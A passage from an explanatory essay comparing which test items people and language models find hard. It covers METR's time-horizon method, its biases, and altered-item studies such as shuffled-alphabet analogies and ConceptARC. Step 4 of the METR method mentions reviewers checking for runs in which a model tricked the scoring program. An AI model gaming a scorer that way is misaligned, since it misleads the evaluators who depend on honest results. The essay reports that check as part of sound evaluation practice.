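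The difficulty estimates for models seem sound. When Kordi and colleagues tested newer models that were not in the leaderboard data, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest. Models therefore largely agree on which items are hard, even when the human measures don't predict that difficulty.

But the study doesn't show that people and models find different items hard, because it didn't measure how often people got each item wrong. The human measures it used didn't consistently agree with one another, so some of them must be poor measures of what people find hard. If a rating has a correlation of only 0.5 with how hard items really are for people, its correlation with how hard they are for models would probably also be about 0.5, even if people and models found exactly the same items hard.

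The leaderboard's 1,324 MATH problems all come from the hardest of that dataset's five levels, so they vary much less in how hard people find them. Some of the other items probably look hard for models only because their answer keys are wrong, which a teacher's rating of the question wouldn't reflect.

Qu and colleagues used problems from all five levels and found more agreement. They estimated the difficulty of the 500 problems in MATH-500 from the results of 140 models. The median difficulty for models generally rose with the level people had assigned, with a few exceptions, such as the easiest level in geometry and the middle level in intermediate algebra. The estimates varied more at higher levels.

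The median difficulty for models can rise with each level even if the correlation across individual problems is weak. Suppose the average difficulty for models rises by 0.3 units per level, and the problems within each level have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The correlation across individual problems is then only about 0.39. If we pick one problem from the lowest level and one from the highest, the one from the lowest level will be harder for models about a fifth of the time.

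Studies that compare models with people's actual answers seem to find more agreement than studies that use ratings. In both StateSight and FriendBench, models tended to do worse on the items that people found harder. Wrong answer keys can create false agreement because people and models are marked wrong on the same items, but that is unlikely here because neither test relied on human judgement for its answers. Still, both tests are small and cover narrow skills, so the pattern may not hold for mathematics or law.

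Some researchers avoid the question by defining difficulty entirely from models' results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, had 35 models answer 2,000 difficult mathematics questions and fitted the Rasch model to the results. They state that the resulting difficulty is a "model-centric metric" rather than a measure of how complex a question is for people. This definition is sensible for their purpose, which was to train a model to rewrite questions so that other models would find them harder. But a question that becomes "more difficult" by this measure isn't necessarily harder for people.

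### Ratings, errors and working time

These studies conflict partly because they define human difficulty differently. An expert rating is a prediction of how demanding an item will be, an error rate is the share of people who got it wrong, and a response time is how long people took to answer.

Ratings, response times and error rates can imply different levels of difficulty, even for a very simple question. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people quickly answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. A teacher might well rate the question as easy because it needs only basic algebra, and people answer it in seconds, yet the error rate is high.

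Adding up 300 numbers by hand takes a long time, but every step is easy, and a careful person will probably get it right. Nearly everyone fails to recall an obscure fact, such as the name of a minor medieval bishop, but they know within seconds that they don't know it, and more time wouldn't help. A language model with a calculator might find both of these easy, as well as the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the puzzle and the bishop's name could both be in its training data.

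The best measure of how hard an item is for people depends on what we want to know. Error rates are closest to what a benchmark records for a model, but two items that everyone solves both have an error rate of zero, even if one took five seconds and the other took five hours. Working time can still separate them, which makes it attractive for tasks that skilled people can usually do. It also lets us express a model's results in units of time, which readers understand.

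### How METR uses working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR study of skilled professionals, proposed using working time to track the progress of AI. The result is a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
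2. It pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the models.
3. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours.
4. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
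5. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the horizon is 2 hours and *s* is 1. The model then succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 27% of four-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 46 minutes.

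Apart from the slope, this is the Rasch formula, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. But the Rasch model estimates difficulty from the solvers' own results, while METR sets it in advance from human times. METR's method therefore depends on human time being a good guide to how hard tasks are for models.

A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

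### Does human time predict what models find hard?

Over a wide range of task lengths, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems rose almost evenly over most of the range, but it barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

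The time a task takes people is a much poorer guide to how hard that individual task is for a model. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on an earlier version of the test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all of the difficulty, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on every one of these tasks. Six attempts at the same task would then all succeed or all fail about 3% of the time, but they did so on about two thirds of the tasks.

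Some of those tasks may have inaccurate human times. Tasks of the same length probably also require different skills, only some of which GPT-5 has. This is differential item functioning, with difficulty measured in hours of human time. We could not have predicted whether GPT-5 could do a task from knowing that it takes a professional two hours.

The differences between fields are probably even larger. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon is 10 hours in programming and 6 minutes in another field, it would probably complete a one-hour programming task and fail a one-hour task in the other field, even though the two are equally hard judged by human time.

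### From one hour to 27 hours

Horizons and the uncertainty about them have both grown quickly. The first three rows come from METR (2026), which enlarged its set of tasks that January. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
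| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, says not to take the last figure literally because the set contained few very long tasks and their human times were more often guesses. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take people at least 8 hours, METR had measured times for only 5 and used estimates for the other 26. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

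The choice of tasks also matters. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Most of the change in the estimates came from the new tasks and from chance, although METR had also changed its testing software.

In November, METR published results on new and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

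The models were weaker on tasks whose success is harder to score, though they were improving there too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When the models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

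Working time would be a poor measure of difficulty for tasks like judging an argument, because a person can spend ten minutes or ten hours and be wrong either way. To compare people and models on this kind of work, someone has to judge the quality of the results, and those judges may disagree.

### Does working time measure difficulty or length?

A task can take a long time because it is hard or because there is a lot of it. METR rules out the most obvious cases of the second kind by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work. For example, it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

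But a coherent task can consist of many easy steps, each with a small chance of a fatal mistake. Suppose a model has a 71% chance of getting through each hour without one. It will complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, even though no hour is harder than any other. The earlier curve, in which longer tasks are more difficult, gave 50%, 27% and 12%. It would be hard to tell these two patterns apart with only a few dozen long tasks. A low score on long tasks may therefore mean that the model can't do some difficult step, or that it can do every step but not reliably enough.

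The professionals in METR's original study also failed about half of their attempts at longer tasks, so a model that completes half of these tasks may be about as reliable as the people whose completion times were used to measure task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes defining a model's horizon as the length of task beyond which it becomes less reliable than people. On this measure, models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had improved much more steeply than on the horizon based on a 50% success rate.

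This is closer to what a human baseline is supposed to measure, but the result depends on why people failed. Some gave up or ran out of time and might have succeeded with better pay or another day, so a model can beat the human success rate without being better at the work.

### People without context

METR says its human times are probably longer than professionals would need in their normal jobs, because the people it hired knew much less about the task. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might need 30 minutes.

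The effect of missing context on the scale depends on how the extra time is spread across tasks. If missing context makes every task take four times as long, a 12-hour horizon becomes 3 hours for someone who already has that context, but the models' ranking and the rate at which their horizons double stay the same. If people instead spend a fixed 20 minutes getting oriented, the short end of the scale is distorted much more than the long end, because a 10-minute task takes 30 minutes while a 10-hour task takes 10 hours and 20 minutes.

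The models start without context, so people who also lack it are the right comparison for measuring difficulty. But readers go wrong when they treat the horizon as a forecast of how much of an experienced employee's work a model can do.

Other definitions of the human worker also give different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's figure. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take a typical AI researcher working without AI help. On some of METR's tasks, people could use language models, which would make them faster and lower the models' horizons. Because the two sets of tasks also differ, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition of the worker.

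### Leaving out the people who failed

METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. Suppose ten skilled people try a task. Three finish it in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other seven give up after 6 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours, although most of the people couldn't finish in 6. The more people fail, the more this method is likely to understate the task's length. This bias, which should be largest on hard tasks, makes models' time horizons look too short.

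ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, the reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

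Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect on the best models. If the recorded times are too short for some long tasks and too long for some short ones, a model's success appears to fall more gradually with task length than it really does. For a model that solves most of the tasks, the fitted curve may then cross 50% at too long a task length. That March, METR (2026) analyzed its own assumptions and estimated that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

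If we could multiply the two corrections, they would nearly cancel, and a 10-hour horizon would become between 9 and 10.3 hours. But nobody has shown that they combine this way, and the 30% figure is very uncertain. For now, the growth of time horizons is better established than the length of any particular model's horizon.

### How far can people calibrate difficulty for models?

Human results predict difficulty for models better for groups of items than for single items. If human and model difficulty have a correlation of 0.5, knowing how hard an item is for people reduces the typical error in predicting its difficulty for models by only 13%. Even a correlation of 0.9 would leave 44% of the original error. With a hundred items, many of the errors cancel out, so human results can still show that one set of items should be harder for models than another. This fails if a whole field is unusually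 easy or hard for models, because those errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

To find out whether people and models struggle with the same items, researchers need to know who got each item right, not just the average human score. Ideally, they would also know how long each person took and the conditions of the test. They also need to test enough people and models. If people solve an item 73% of the time and models of equal ability solve it 27% of the time, about 15 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 56% against 44%, would take about 250 of each. Running one model 250 times doesn't count as testing 250 models, because every run shares the same weaknesses.

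None of the studies above had both enough models and enough human data. Kordi and colleagues had thousands of models but no human answers, while StateSight had 30 adults but only two models. METR has many models and human attempts, but few people tried each task, and most of the longest tasks in its January set had no measured human times.

Checking many items also produces false alarms. If people and models found exactly the same items hard, a test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 5 items out of 100. Before treating a flagged item as evidence of a missing ability, researchers should repeat the comparison with new people and different models. They should also check the answer key and the materials each group received.

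## Can changing the items in a controlled way separate the explanations?

Two items from the same benchmark usually differ in many ways, so when a model solves one and fails the other, we can't tell which difference mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one feature of an item and keeping the rest the same. They give both versions to people and to models, then compare how much each group's scores fall.

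Suppose a benchmark asks questions such as which day comes three days after Tuesday. In the altered version, each question first lists the days of an invented week in a new order. If people and the model lose about the same number of points, the new questions are probably harder in general. If only the model's score falls, the drop comes from something specific to the model or to the way its testers ran it. If only people's scores fall, they may be losing their place in the list.

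The measure of interest is the excess drop:

(model's original score − model's altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

If people fall from 90% to 85% and the model falls from 85% to 45%, the model's excess drop is 40 − 5, or 35 points. All four scores have some sampling error, and each adds uncertainty to the excess drop. With 100 independent answers behind each score, the 95% interval for the excess drop is about 15 points either way, so 35 points would be clear evidence of a difference but 10 points would not.

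### Why the scale matters

The log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a 5-point fall from 99% counts for more than a 5-point fall from 60%. On this scale, people in the example fall by 0.46 and the model by 1.94. The excess drop is about 1.5, which means that, relative to the original questions, the altered ones are about 1.5 log-odds units harder for the model than for people. This is the same quantity as in differential item functioning.

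The two scales agree here, but they can conflict. Suppose people fall from 99% to 95% and a model falls from 60% to 50%. The model falls further in percentage points (10 against 4), but people fall further in log-odds (1.65 against 0.41), because their error rate has risen fivefold while the model's has risen by a quarter. Neither answer is wrong. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024), a paper on statistical method, defines "no interaction" separately for each scale for similar reasons. The safest approach is to rely on results that hold on both scales, or to compare people and models that start from similar scores.

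If people get everything right on both versions, their drop is zero on any scale, even if the second version took them much more effort. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated test so easy that a quarter of the test-takers had perfect scores. Two different scales of ability did equally badly at ranking the best test-takers, because a scale can't separate people whose answers are identical.

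### When people's scores fall too

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether language models can still tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the words are rare. Three native English speakers also judged 720 pairs of sentences. On the constructions where models had declined, the speakers were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest words when they made a decision. Their "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and they increasingly gave unknown words as the reason. If we count those answers as failures, their accuracy fell from about 82% to 59%.

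The models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the same items, but by 4.2 points on items where at least two of the three people supported the intended answer. So more than a third of the models' decline came from sentences that people also found doubtful. Without the human judgements, readers could easily have blamed the whole decline on the models' grammar.

### The shuffled alphabet

The best-known dispute about this method concerns letter-string analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles at least as well as college students, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

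Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. To test this, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, reordered the alphabet, printed the new order above each puzzle, and found that GPT-3 did much worse than people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this more systematically, first in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* and then at greater length in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave 263 people 14 puzzles each.

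On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell when the ordinary alphabet was replaced, most sharply with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75% and GPT-4 scored 45%. On the hardest puzzles, which combined three further complications such as reversed order, scores didn't fall much for people or models, but only because both already did badly with the ordinary alphabet.

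### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the new alphabet had added a second task. To find the rule, a solver has to count how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were never more than two places apart.

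To test this explanation, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code. One group of 99 people solved puzzles based on neighbouring letters, and another 97 solved puzzles based on letters two places apart. GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, far below people, but it did about as well as people when it could run code. When the researchers told this version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Reasoning step by step without code helped only a little.

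Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter follows b in the new alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter. In their own checks, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved.

Both findings can be true, because naming the letter after b is a different task from noticing that two given letters are one or two places apart. A solver needs to notice the spacing to discover the rule, and to name the right letter to apply it.

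It is also unclear whether the code removed an unfair burden or undid the alteration. GPT-4's programs replaced letters with their positions, so that b f z t → b f z n became 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, which is a familiar kind of puzzle again. Webb and colleagues accept this, but point out that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that nobody told GPT-4 to do so. The result shows that GPT-4 could convert the puzzle into numbers on its own and then find the rule, but not that it could reason well about the unfamiliar alphabet directly.

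The code didn't help with every type of puzzle, either. An earlier version of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's (2024) reply lists the errors by type. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with neighbouring letters and 30 of 60 with the wider spacing. It failed all 20 puzzles that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, but in 16 of those its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's illustration, a solver who sees b f g h i repaired to e f g h i might conclude that the first letter should always become e. About 39% of people's errors in their study also followed an alternative rule. Because the examples in these puzzles can fit more than one rule, some of the answers marked wrong, for both GPT-4 and people, are just less common answers.

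### A change that adds no counting

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a type of puzzle in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of digits. In one version, the gap could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols, which meant leaving out puzzles that depend on numerical order.

| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
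|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The excess drop is about 39 points (33.3 + 5.6) for the moved gap and less than one point for the symbols. Different people took each version, which may be why the human score rose, but the change of participants can't explain much of a 39-point difference.

Moving the gap adds no counting, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions when asked, so the counting objection can't explain this fall. Another mismatch might explain it, because the model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training. Lewis and Mitchell didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, so the result applies only to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 giving short answers.

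### Children, adults and newer models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave letter-string puzzles to adults, children aged 7 to 9, and four models. Each puzzle appeared in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols | Drop, ordinary to symbols | Excess over adults |
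|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | −1 | |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | −5 | |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 37 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | 46 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | 52 | 53 |

The children are an especially useful comparison because they started slightly below Claude 3.5. Their scores therefore had plenty of room to rise or fall, and the choice of scale matters little. The children improved by 5 points, while Claude lost 22.

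The researchers also checked whether each model could find the letters before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble finding its place in the list probably doesn't explain its drop in performance. Llama did badly on this check with the symbols, so the same trouble might explain its drop. All four models had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

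Models from 2026 do far better on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet puzzles. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five such models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*.

| | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
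| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, from the earlier study | | 51.5% |

Long and colleagues didn't test the models on the ordinary alphabet or test any new people, so we can't calculate an excess drop. But GPT-5.4 can't have lost more than 2.7 points to the shuffling, because its score on the ordinary alphabet could be at most 100%. Whatever held GPT-4 to 21.7% was not a permanent limit of language models. GLM-5.3's 29.5% is much harder to interpret, because the shuffled alphabet may have lowered its score, or it may be poor at these puzzles in any alphabet.

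This shuffled alphabet has also been public since 2023, so it may be in the newer models' training data. A newly shuffled alphabet would be a better test and is easy to make.

Newer models can still be sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that every model it tested did worse on some kinds of altered problem, although the stronger ones coped well with changes that preserved the meaning.

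### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model's original score can be misleading if some of its right answers came from a rule the test's designers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows how a few coloured grids change and asks the solver to change another grid in the same way. The puzzles test simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

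The researchers asked three models to give both the answer and the rule they had found. They compared these rules with rules people had written in an earlier study, and sorted them into intended rules, unintended rules that fitted the examples, and wrong rules.

One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which happened to be the correct answer.

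OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, slightly more than people's 73%. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its right answers, compared with about 7% for people. If we count only right answers with the intended rule, o3's score falls to 55%. People's score falls to between 54% and 68%, a range because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. If those rules matched the intended ones as often as the classified rules did, people would score about 67%, about 12 points above o3.

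The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. They read the grids as digits while people saw colours, so only the models could be misled by the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to read digits. The rule a model states may also differ from how it found its answer, though the answer matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

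Unintended rules also affect the excess drop. Suppose an alteration breaks every shortcut but leaves the intended rule intact. On the figures above, o3's score would fall by about 21 points and people's by 5 or 6, although the altered puzzles would be no harder for anyone who had understood the originals. But if the shortcuts also worked on the altered puzzles, neither score would fall, and the comparison would not reveal the shortcuts.

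Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 after replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "&" and "@". Its ARC-AGI-1 score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another, and its ARC-AGI-2 score fell by 6 and 10 points. The choice of characters is arbitrary, so the scores probably fell because the model was used to digits. This test needs no human group, since people see colours whichever characters are used.

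### Right rules, wrong answers

The opposite problem appeared when the models saw ConceptARC as images. With programming tools available both times, o3's score fell from 75.6% on text to 29.2% on images. But the share of puzzles for which it stated the intended rule fell only from about 57% to 40%. Much of the drop in score therefore came from errors in carrying out the rule, such as misjudging the size of the grid. From the scores alone, o3 would seem to have lost most of its understanding of the puzzles.

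Another way to find out whether a model has grasped a rule is to test it on that rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles and gave each one ten test grids instead of three. They made new puzzles partly because the originals have been public since 2023. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

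If a model's successes were spread at random, a 63.5% success rate would produce ten out of ten only about 1% of the time, so the model must have understood some puzzles much better than others. It may also have understood more than the 24% of puzzles on which it got all ten grids right, because a solver who knows the rule but slips on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Without people's results on the same ten grids, we don't know how many slips to expect.

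### What can go wrong

A change meant to affect people and models equally may add work for only one of them. The shuffled alphabet may have done this to GPT-4, and a longer list of rules could do it to people by straining their memory. Matching the test conditions helps, as does separately testing the extra skill that the change may require, as Stevenson and colleagues did.

Memorised answers can cause a drop in score even when the new items are no harder. If a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 original items and can solve 60% of any others, it will score 68% on the originals and 60% on the new ones. The 8-point drop occurs because memorisation inflated the first score, so it isn't evidence that the model is poor at solving new items.

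A model that already fails nearly every item can't score much lower, so a small drop doesn't always indicate robustness. Human scores close to 100% can also hide a drop in performance. The best original items are ones that both models and people solve often but not always.

### When to test both versions

If we only want to know whether the altered items are solvable, testing people on those items is enough, and it costs about half as much as testing them on both versions. Testing both is worth the extra cost when the reason for a gap is in dispute.

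In the invented example, if we had only the scores on the altered questions, 85% for people and 45% for the model, the model might be weak at this kind of question, the panel might be unusually good, or the harness might be losing part of the model's input. The scores on the original questions make all three less likely, because the model scored 85% on them with the same harness, only 5 points behind the same panel. Anything that affects both versions equally largely cancels out when we compare the two gaps.

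People don't have to outscore the model on the ordinary items for the comparison to reveal a weakness. GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet but lost to them by 19 points on puzzles in symbols. A single human score on the ordinary puzzles would have given no hint of that weakness.
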